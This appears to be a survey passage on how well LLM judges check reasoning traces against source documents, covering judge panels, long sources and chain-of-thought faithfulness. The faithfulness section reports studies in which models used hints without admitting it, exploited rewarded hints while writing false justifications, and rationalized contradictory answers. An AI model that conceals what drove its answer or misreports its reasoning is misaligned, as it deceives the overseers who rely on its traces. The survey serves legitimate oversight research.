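Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each trace, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. These cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% when placed at the start of the trace, but only to 39.2% when placed at the end. The statements didn't affect whether the answer was right, so the judge was partly reacting to how smoothly the trace read. Replacing true statements with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, but using more false statements didn't consistently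 have a larger effect. Despite the paper's title, these experiments varied coherence and accuracy, not length.

The main reply is that these judges had no source document. They had to decide from memory whether an answer was true, so the trace was their only new evidence. A judge of grounding can compare each claim with the document, which should make it harder to persuade. These judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and they judged answers rather than steps. The effect on grounding checks could therefore be much smaller, especially if the judge sees each claim without the surrounding prose. It would probably be largest for claims that the judge can't easily find in the source, because the judge would then have little evidence besides the trace.

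### Panels of judges

In August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues tested in *Reasoning Jury* whether several judges do better than one. They used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to very hard maths problems in which people had marked about 42% of the steps as wrong. Each judge first listed the faulty steps on its own, then debated its list with the other judges. A moderator model that could see only the discussion chose who spoke next and wrote the final verdict.

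The main measure was Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of good steps passed. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone, and a panel of five strong models that included it scored 84.4. The other four scored 81.7 as a panel, while the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.7 alone. Panels of weaker models gained more. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, scored 67 to 69 individually and 82.3 together. Running that panel on all 200 solutions cost $12, while a single pass by Opus 4.6 cost $79.

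The gains came mainly from detecting more bad steps, but false alarms also increased. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies. The last column shows the result of applying both rates to a set of steps of which only 5% are bad.

| Judge or panel | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision on Hard2Verify | Precision if 5% of steps are bad |
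|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83% | 15% | 79% | 23% |
| Five strong models, after debate | 87% | 18% | 78% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b alone (average of three) | 54% | 7% | 85% | 30% |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after debate | 79% | 14% | 81% | 23% |
| Five small or medium open models, after debate | 77% | 15% | 78% | 21% |
| The same five, by majority vote | 38% | 2% | 93% | 48% |

GPT-5.4 is newer than the judges in *C2-Faith*, and it was by far the best single judge here. But its 79% precision depends on the share of steps that were wrong. If one step in 20 were wrong and its error rates stayed the same, more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. Its false alarm rate might be lower on easier material, but these results give little reason to think newer judges have solved the base-rate problem.

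Wang and colleagues conclude that majority voting does badly because judges rarely agree on the exact step, so the vote misses most errors. That is right by Balanced F1, but the majority vote is the best option in the table for someone who needs few false alarms. Combining every judge's flags captured most of the benefit of the debate, so most of the gain seems to come from having several independent attempts. All the scores were much lower on DeltaBench, which covers science, coding and general reasoning as well as maths. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 there, and GPT-5.4 alone scored 61.8.

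Panels help less when the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one short text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, which is roughly what a judge of grounding does with a very short source. Each item had labels from 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

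*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best single judge was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%, although a developer would need labelled data to know which judge to pick. Having the judges reason first raised the correlation to 0.456.

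Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they might seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

This may be partly because people often disagreed about Kohli's items, so a judge could be counted as wrong for siding with a large minority. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

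*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for product labelling, where 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel with few effective votes can be useful. The two studies differ on whether mixing model families helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families.

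These results are compatible with the gains in *Reasoning Jury*. A majority vote catches an error only if most of the judges notice it, while pooling their flags catches it if any one of them does. In *C2-Faith*, all three judges caught 79.8% of the altered steps, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining them could bring detection above 98%. But a panel that accepted every judge's flags would have a false alarm rate of at least 29.6%, because it would include all of DeepSeek-V3.1's false alarms. And no way of combining verdicts will find an ungrounded step that every judge misses.

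## Whether judges stay accurate when the source is long

GRACE's judges read sources of a few pages, and the judges in *C2-Faith* had no document at all. To check a reasoning step against a 300-page contract, a developer must give the judge either the whole contract, in which it may overlook the decisive sentence, or only the passages a search ranks closest to the step, which may not include that sentence.

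### Whole source or selected passages

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a common way of checking summaries against selected passages. An encoder turns every sentence of the summary and the source into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each summary sentence, the checker retrieves the most similar source sentences, along with some of the text around each one. It then scores the summary sentence against each snippet and keeps the highest score.

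This rule works badly for a step such as the subtraction in the bridge trace, which needs two passages at once. Each extra snippet also adds a chance of a wrong match. If an irrelevant snippet seems to support a claim 2% of the time, and errors are independent, at least one of ten irrelevant snippets will seem to support it 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

A passage that closely matches a claim can still mislead a judge. In one example from *LongNovel* (2026), which tests judges on summaries of novels, an unnamed narrator kneels before a master's grave for three thousand years. The faulty summary says that Su Qin, a character who appears only in a later chapter, did the kneeling. A search would easily find the grave scene, but the narrator there is just "I", so a judge needs the later chapter to see the mistake.

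Absence is the hardest thing to check from passages, because no single passage can prove that something is missing from a book. When a search finds no support for "Birch replaced Alder," either the source has none or the search missed it, and the checker gives the same verdict in both cases. The same problem arises when the model claims that something is absent, as in "the contract sets no notice period," because confirming this requires checking the whole contract.

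Reading the whole source avoids these problems but takes more computation. With a source of 100,000 tokens and a trace of 30 steps, judging the steps one at a time means about 3 million tokens of input, unless the system can reuse its computation on the source. Selecting 2,000 tokens for each step cuts that to 60,000. Judging all 30 steps in one prompt takes little more than 100,000, but the judge has to search the source for evidence on all 30 steps at once.

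### How much of the source a judge needs

The main evidence for selecting passages comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho. They changed what a judge saw while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same.

Researchers first measured how much seeing the source improves a judge's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged whether the source supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the source. Opus, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, did far worse without the source than Gemini did with it. Paying for a stronger judge is therefore unlikely to make up for a search that misses the evidence.

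Kumar and colleagues then tested how much of the source Gemini needed, using 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved passages. Gemini found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked when it was given the full source, and 90.8% when it was given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance.

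The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge still found 87.0% of the errors when it received the other 89% of the source, without the nearest sentences. Detection therefore depended very little on which part of the source the judge saw. False alarms are more informative, because they nearly tripled when the nearest sentences were missing. The judge seems to have used those sentences mainly to recognize correct claims.

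Kumar and colleagues don't report the lengths of their sources, but the ones from RAGTruth were short. The longest document in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens, according to *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), while long context, as defined above, begins at roughly 16,000. Finding the right three sentences is much easier in a document of that length than in a novel. It is also unclear how the 11% would scale. In a source of 100,000 tokens, 11% is 11,000 tokens, but three sentences are only about 100 tokens.

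The same problem affects their test of irrelevant material. Detection fell from 92.3% to 90.3% when the true source was hidden among two irrelevant documents, to 88.7% with five and to 87.3% with ten. Even if all eleven documents had been as long as RAGTruth's longest, the total would have been about 29,000 tokens. Unrelated documents are probably also easier to ignore than other chapters of the same book, which mention the same people and places.

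Giving the judge a wrong passage hurt its accuracy more than giving it extra passages. In a run with less detailed instructions, the judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with the source for a different question. A search that returns a plausible but irrelevant passage could therefore be worse than one that returns nothing.

The results for summaries are less encouraging for either approach. On a set that Kumar and colleagues describe as long-document summarisation, seeing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. They suggest that the judge could not use a source that long. Selecting five passages per claim made no clear difference (0.692 before and 0.680 after), and asking the judge to restate the source before its verdict lowered the score to 0.665. But on RAGTruth, numbering the source sentences and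 requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while detection fell by only half a point.

The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 specific predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met their targets, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. In the RAGTruth tests above, a small language model also checked whether each error the judge reported matched a marked error, and no person reviewed the results.

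Verdicts made without the necessary evidence do more harm when a program acts on them. In one experiment, a judge saw a model's response but not the instructions behind it. The model then revised the response using the judge's report of what was wrong, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any report raised the share to 87%. A developer who has a model rewrite every flagged step could damage a sound trace in the same way if the search keeps missing the evidence.

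### Judges that read the whole source

*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, tests judges on much longer texts. Each of its 600 items pairs an extract from Chinese or English fiction with a summary, and half of the summaries contain errors. There are 200 items at 16,000 tokens, 200 at 32,000, and 100 each at 64,000 and 100,000. The judge scores each summary as a whole from 0 to 5, and a score below 3 counts as a flag.

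The table shows balanced accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets for the two longest lengths. The last two columns compare the shortest length with the longest.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 | 100,000 | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.680 (0.59–0.77) | 0.670 (0.58–0.76) | 75% → 68% | 24% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.680 (0.61–0.75) | 0.670 (0.60–0.74) | 58% → 36% | 7% → 2% |
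| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.640 (0.58–0.71) | 0.680 (0.61–0.75) | 59% → 38% | 4% → 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.810 (0.73–0.88) | 0.740 (0.65–0.82) | 77% → 78% | 20% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.830 (0.76–0.90) | 0.830 (0.75–0.90) | 73% → 82% | 16% → 16% |

Four of the five judges did worse at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000, while DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better. The individual changes are uncertain. For Claude, a rough calculation from its error rates puts the true change anywhere between a fall of about 20 points and a rise of 2 or 3. Its decline doesn't look steady either, since it had dropped to 0.665 by 32,000 tokens and stayed near that level. The difference between judges is clearer, with DeepSeek-v4-flash 16 points ahead of Claude at 100,000 tokens, so the choice of judge probably matters more than source length over this range.

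Claude and DeepSeek-v3 had identical balanced accuracy at both ends of the range, but they made different kinds of errors. Claude raised more false alarms on the longest texts, while DeepSeek-v3 passed almost everything and missed nearly two-thirds of the faulty summaries.

The summaries also got longer as the sources did, from about 900 words to about 1,500, so some of the decline may be due to the judges having more to check. The labels are another weakness, because other models wrote and labelled 232 of the 600 summaries, and people validated only 204 of the 600.

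Smaller models did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at 64,000 and 100,000 tokens because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary and never returned a valid verdict. Qwen3-8B scored 0.480 at 100,000 tokens, which is about chance, but training on examples of up to about 32,000 tokens raised that to 0.760. This is promising for small judges, but the training and test summaries came from the same process, so the model may have partly learned the typical signs of an inserted error.

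#### The effect of judge reasoning and prompt order

Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict had mixed effects. At 100,000 tokens, it raised Claude's score from 0.670 to 0.750 and lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.670 to 0.610. GPT-5.2's score barely changed. With 100 items, these differences could be partly due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that reasoning generally keeps judges accurate on long sources.

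Prompt order affected some judges more than others. At 64,000 tokens, moving the summary from after the novel to before it lowered Claude's score from 0.680 to 0.400, but GPT-5.2's only from 0.810 to 0.780. Putting the text to be checked after the source is therefore a sensible default.

#### Showing the judge part of the novel

*LongNovel* also tested a form of retrieval. The system split each summary into short segments and matched each one to part of the novel. If a segment failed, the system checked it again against the full text, and the summary passed only if every segment did. GPT-5.2's score barely changed, going from 0.810 to 0.830 at 64,000 tokens and from 0.740 to 0.750 at 100,000. DeepSeek-v3's score fell to 0.510 and 0.500 at those lengths.

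DeepSeek-v3's problem was false alarms. At 64,000 tokens, it flagged 2% of the faithful summaries when it judged them whole and 84% when it judged them in segments. If a summary has 20 segments and errors are independent, a false alarm rate of about 9% per segment would produce the 84%. Larger segments, which meant fewer verdicts per summary, improved its accuracy.

This experiment provides little evidence about narrow retrieval, because the system showed the judge an average of 36,000 to 38,000 tokens of the 64,000-token texts and about 59,000 of the 100,000-token ones. The second check also prevented a summary from failing solely because of a missed passage. The experiment mainly tested whether a judge can make many small decisions without accumulating errors, and GPT-5.2 was much better at this than DeepSeek-v3.

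#### What the judges got wrong

Some failures were simple oversights. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion, and another 70,000 go to a different war. DeepSeek-v4-flash gave full marks to a summary that sent the 70,000 to the rebellion. Other judges found faults that weren't there. GLM-4-9B marked the phrase "striking Alec with her glove" as wrong and gave the same words as the correction. Judges also mistook paraphrases for errors, failed to see that a series of specific actions justified a general description, and sometimes identified an error but then concluded there was none.

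Errors about the order or causes of events were the hardest to detect. GPT-5.2 detected 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of errors in the order of events. A wrong number usually conflicts with one sentence, while checking the order of two events may require comparing passages many chapters apart.

These rates count an error as found only if the judge describes that error. The balanced accuracy scores don't require this, so a judge can get credit for flagging a faulty summary even if the sentence it objects to is correct. Those scores therefore probably overstate how well these judges would identify the faulty step in a trace.

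### Other evidence on long sources

Liu and colleagues (March 2026) built a small checker that reads up to 32,000 tokens and labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. They compared it with a checker that cut documents off at about 8,000 tokens. The test had 337 items averaging about 17,500 tokens, and the researchers had inserted errors into half of the answers. The long-context checker had a detection rate of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for the shorter-context one.

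That is strong evidence against checking only the start of a document, but it doesn't show that reading everything beats selecting passages. Liu and colleagues argue that splitting a document fails when evidence spans several sections, but their main comparison was with truncating the document, not searching it for relevant passages. The full-document checker's detection rate, together with its F1 of 0.50, implies a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

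One possible reason is that the underlying model has trouble using distant information. In a separate test, it could reliably use information up to roughly 2,000 tokens away but struggled at 4,000. So although the checker can take in up to 32,000 tokens, it may use distant evidence much less well. Its advantage is speed, since it can process 16,000 tokens in about 32 milliseconds.

When evidence was missing, the truncated checker passed nearly all of the errors, while the judges in Kumar and colleagues' study that had no source flagged most of the text in error-free answers. A developer therefore can't predict whether a failed search will lead to missed errors or false alarms without testing the particular checker.

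*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested the newest judges on 243 inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The judges chose the better of two responses to each input. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 72%, so a leading model won't necessarily score well on long inputs.

Most of Subramanian's study concerns decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. The accuracy of Kev-4B, a small decision model, fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to about 58% at 8,000. The two best-known larger models in the test, Jev 1.14 and pplx-decider 1.2, averaged 70.8%. Subramanian therefore recommends selecting relevant passages before giving a long input to a small decision model. This advice is plausible, but the test did not compare selected passages with full inputs. Choosing the better response is also an easier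 task in one respect, because a judge can prefer the right response without checking every claim. The group with the longest inputs had only 17 pairs.

### From summaries to reasoning steps

A single reasoning step should be easier to judge than a 1,500-word summary because it is much shorter. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. On *LongNovel*, the same model's balanced accuracy on whole summaries never exceeded 0.60. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the sources in the sentence test were probably shorter. But a judge that does badly on whole summaries may still be useful on individual steps, as long as the developer accounts for false alarms adding up over many steps.

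Finding evidence for a trace is probably harder than finding it for a summary. A summary usually follows the order of the story, so the retrieval system in *LongNovel* never moved backwards through the novel. But a trace can jump from the last chapter to the first. Its steps also depend on one another, so a step such as "So the first one is older" gives a search almost nothing to match.

A judge that can see the earlier steps, as in Pham and colleagues' work, can interpret such a step but may still lack the evidence for it. If a conclusion combines facts from four earlier steps, the judge may need a separate set of source passages for each. If it instead relies on the earlier steps without checking them, it can approve a conclusion based on an invented fact.

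Traces also contain plans, which a judge could flag as unsupported. A search on "I will look for the termination clause" might return that clause, but the contract never says that anyone will look for it. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) labels each step as planning, fact, reasoning, conclusion or answer. A checker could use such labels to skip plans and to give reasoning steps more context than facts. But one sentence can contain both a plan and a fact, as in "I need the notice period, which is 30 days," and a checker that skipped it would not verify the 30 days.

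Dividing a long trace into steps is another source of error. *Reasoning Jury* warns that a language model's divisions change from run to run and that the model may alter the text, so it splits traces at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence instead. This keeps the wording intact, but a single step can then hold several claims that need different passages.

Comparing each reasoning step with a model solution, as the judge in *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* does, could avoid the need for the long source, but it may also lead the judge to flag correct steps. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary as well as the news article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618 because it flagged many correct sentences. They think this was because the reference didn't include those points. A reference helped on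 questions with one right answer, but reasoning steps are probably more like summaries, since several routes can lead to the same answer.

A reasonable compromise is to check each step against selected passages first and send only the failures to a judge with the whole source. If each of the 30 steps gets 2,000 tokens of passages and five fail, the first round takes 60,000 tokens and the second 500,000, compared with 3 million for checking every step against the whole source separately. The second round can pass a grounded step whose evidence the search missed. It can't catch a step that wrongly passed the first round, such as one that puts Su Qin at the grave, so steps about identity, order, cause or absence should probably go straight to the judge with the whole source.

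## The case that a grounded trace does not show how the answer was reached

Even a judge that labelled every step correctly could not observe how the model reached its answer. The model could take its answer from memory, or from a cue in the question, and then write steps that the source happens to support.

Suppose a lawyer asks what notice period a contract sets. The model writes "Clause 14 sets a notice period of 30 days" and answers "30 days". Clause 14 does set that period, so the step is grounded. The model could have reached its answer in at least three ways:

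- It found the figure in the clause, wrote it down, and based the answer on what it had written.
- It found the figure while processing the contract, before it wrote anything, and the written step made no difference.
- It expected 30 days because most such contracts set that period, and then found a clause that agreed.

The trace is identical in all three cases, and the lawyer can confirm the answer by reading clause 14. But how the model reached the answer matters for the next contract, which sets 45 days. A model that relies on its expectations may answer "30 days" again. A grounding check would catch the error if the trace misquoted the clause.

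The disagreement is about how often models rationalize in this way and how much it reduces the value of a trace.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

The argument draws heavily on two 2023 studies described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues cut the trace short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. The effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

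In April 2025, Anthropic applied the hint design to two models trained to write long traces, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, confirmed that the model had used it, and checked whether the model mentioned it in its trace. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

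The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

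Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option. This happened 10,276 times, and the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests R1's rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

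The rates depended on the judging method. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which used keyword rules and sent unclear cases to a panel of three LLM judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same responses. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged a message about unauthorized access 79.4% of the time, but a professor's opinion only 53.9% of the time and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5%. The last two are more like the hints in document work, where a lawyer might write, "I think the notice period is 30 days, but please check."

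Someone who reads only the final response would miss most of the models' references to the hint. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces and none of its final responses.

None of these questions came with a document that contained the answer. Anthropic also points out that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that a model may be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder ones. Combining facts from distant parts of a long contract could be such a task.

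### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for rationalization on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026). They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one film came out later than another. One question in each pair reverses the other, so exactly one has the answer "yes". They collected ten responses to each question from 15 models.

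They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points on questions of that kind.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from their hemispheres and answered "no" in 99% of responses. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also answered "no" in 63% of responses. One of these responses included the argument that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

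The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Claude's figure is not directly comparable to the 25% in the hint experiment because the two have different denominators. The 25% covers only responses that a hint had influenced, while the 0.04% covers all pairs, most of which probably gave the model nothing to rationalize.

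Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. They think rationalization is more likely because the changes in facts were systematic, and because probes of the models' internal states could partly predict which way the models would lean before the reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

A judge with the source could catch some of this behaviour. Models often gave different facts for the two questions, such as two release dates for the same film, and the judge could see that at least one was wrong. Switching between standards of argument is harder to catch because every factual statement in both traces may be true. Asking a document question both ways round is therefore an easy extra check. However, a model that always answered from memory could pass it, and Arcuschin and colleagues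 warn that consistent answers are necessary but not sufficient for process faithfulness.

### Answers that form before the trace states them

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure when a model settles on its answer. It studies nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. Its main tool is the logit lens, which converts the network's state partway through its computation into probabilities for the next word, as if the computation were finished.

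One study measured the model's probability for the correct answer after each step of a trace and treated anything above 0.3 as commitment. It also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two signals matched on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement depended heavily on the problems. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic puzzles and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

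In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model kept writing while the probability of the answer barely changed. Li, Yang and colleagues call these "confabulated steps" and interpret them as text written after the model had reached its answer. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the trace off at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Both results suggest that the answer didn't depend on much of this text.

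The 58.0% is a share of mismatches, not of all steps. The most direct sign of early commitment would be a probability that settles at least two steps before the answer appears in the text. That pattern made up only 1.4% of mismatches, and 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without it. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a model settling early on a wrong one.

When a model commits early to an answer about a document, that answer could still come from the source, even if the written steps contributed nothing. The model processes the whole source before it writes its first word, so it could find both dates in the bridge example and work out the answer at that point. This study used no long documents, so it provides evidence about whether answers depend on the written steps, but not about whether they depend on a source.

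### The crossed-evidence experiment

To separate the influence of the trace from that of the source, a researcher has to make the two disagree. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, did this in October 2026 with multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue:

1. They took the passages that support an answer and replaced the answer throughout with another of the same type. One edit changed the birthplace of the television host Jimmy Fallon.
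2. They had a model answer from each version and kept the pair only if it gave the expected answer both times. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.
3. The model under test wrote a trace from each version. They kept pairs in which each trace stated the answer from its own version and not the other.
4. They paired each trace with the other version of the passages and asked the model for a final answer.

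In the bridge example, the edited source would give 1964 as the year Birch opened, which makes the answer 33 instead of 23.

| | Trace written from the 1954 version | Trace written from the 1964 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Current source gives 1954** | No conflict: 23 | 23 follows the source, 33 follows the trace |
| **Current source gives 1964** | 33 follows the source, 23 follows the trace | No conflict: 33 |

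Li, Shi and Li asked for the final answer in two ways, using the same trace and passages in both. In a *continuation*, the passages come first, the stored trace goes into the model's own thinking section, and the model answers straight away. In a *separate call*, the model receives a new request containing the question, the trace and then the passages, with thinking turned off.

The table shows results when the model had only the supporting passages. The middle columns give the percentage points of accuracy the trace added when it agreed with the source. The last two columns give the share of conflicts in which the answer followed the current source.

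| Model and questions | Gain from trace, continuation | Gain from trace, separate call | Followed source, continuation | Followed source, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
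| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

When gpt-oss-20b continued from its own thinking, it followed the current source in 24.0% of HotpotQA conflicts. When it received the same trace in a separate call, it followed the source in 78.0%. Deleting the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both setups, so a test that only deletes traces would show that the trace helps but miss this difference in which source the answer follows when the trace and the document disagree.

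The order of the material explains much of the gap for two of the models. When the separate call put the passages before the trace, source-following on HotpotQA fell by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B. Whatever comes last seems to influence these models' answers more. Source-following fell by only 7.2 points for gpt-oss-20b, so most of its gap must come from the other differences, which are the trace's placement and the instructions.

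Telling Qwen3-14B to check its trace didn't help. It followed the outdated trace in 72.2% of HotpotQA conflicts without the instruction and 73.6% with it. But when it reasoned again from the current passages, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it followed the source in 86.6% of conflicts.

#### What the conflicts reveal about traces and memory

In these results, the content of the trace clearly affected the answer. In continuations, the tested models repeated the trace's outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts. In a related test on four Qwen3 models, Li, Shi and Li replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the full source was still in the prompt.

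But most of this influence seems to come from the trace's conclusion. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the trace gave accuracy within two points of keeping all of it. The earlier steps may have helped the models write that line, but this experiment can't show whether they did. A judge could therefore find every step grounded and still not know whether any step before the last affected the answer.

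The experiment also gives some evidence about memory. In continuations on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the outdated trace in 77.1% of conflicts when the trace contained the original answer, and in 61.7% when it contained the invented one. Knowledge of the original answer could explain the difference, but so could leftover clues in the edited passages. When Qwen3-14B reasoned afresh, it followed the edited passages in 83.4% of cases, despite notes that gave the original answer. Memory therefore doesn't seem to override a short source that plainly contradicts it. But the 83.4% figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the model's earlier traces had followed each version.

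The contexts were short. HotpotQA has ten paragraphs per question, and the researchers cut MuSiQue's passages at 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. The results in the table come from even shorter contexts. Adding the irrelevant paragraphs lowered gpt-oss-20b's source-following on MuSiQue from 62.1% to 41.3% in the separate call. A long contract contains far more irrelevant text, so models might follow an outdated trace more often there, but the experiment didn't test this.

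The models were also fairly small, apart from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In separate calls, that model followed the source in 58.4% of HotpotQA conflicts. Removing its trace changed 23.9% of its answers, while removing all the passages after it had written the trace changed only 6.9%. The passages may still have been important, since the trace could already have contained what the model needed from them.

### Whether a judge can tell from the text

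A judge that reads a trace can't run any of these experiments, so it has to look for signs in the wording. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen et al.) tests how well this works on 1,183 traces from four models, covering logic, maths, biology and general factual questions. Human annotators labelled process faithfulness from visible signs. The most common signs were skipped steps (24.4%) and selective explanation (19.7%).

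Of the 790 traces that reached a right answer, the annotators labelled 185 (23%) as unfaithful. Of the 393 that reached a wrong answer, they labelled 189 (48%) as faithful, since a trace can accurately show the reasoning that led to a mistake.

Shen and colleagues then compared 11 ways to detect the unfaithful traces. LLM judges did best overall. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four subject areas for a judge that assessed the whole trace, a judge that looked for errors in individual steps, and random guessing.

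| Model that wrote the traces | Judge of whole trace | Judge of step errors | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 66.6 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.8 | 61.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2 | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.4 | 38.9 | 23.4 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more plausible traces, which makes unfaithfulness harder to detect. But this may explain only part of the lower detection scores, because random guessing also scores lower on the stronger models. Those models probably produce fewer unfaithful traces, and F1 falls when the target is rare. The whole-trace judge beats guessing by 31 to 34 points for the first three models and by 24 for Gemini, so only Gemini's traces look clearly harder to judge on this comparison.

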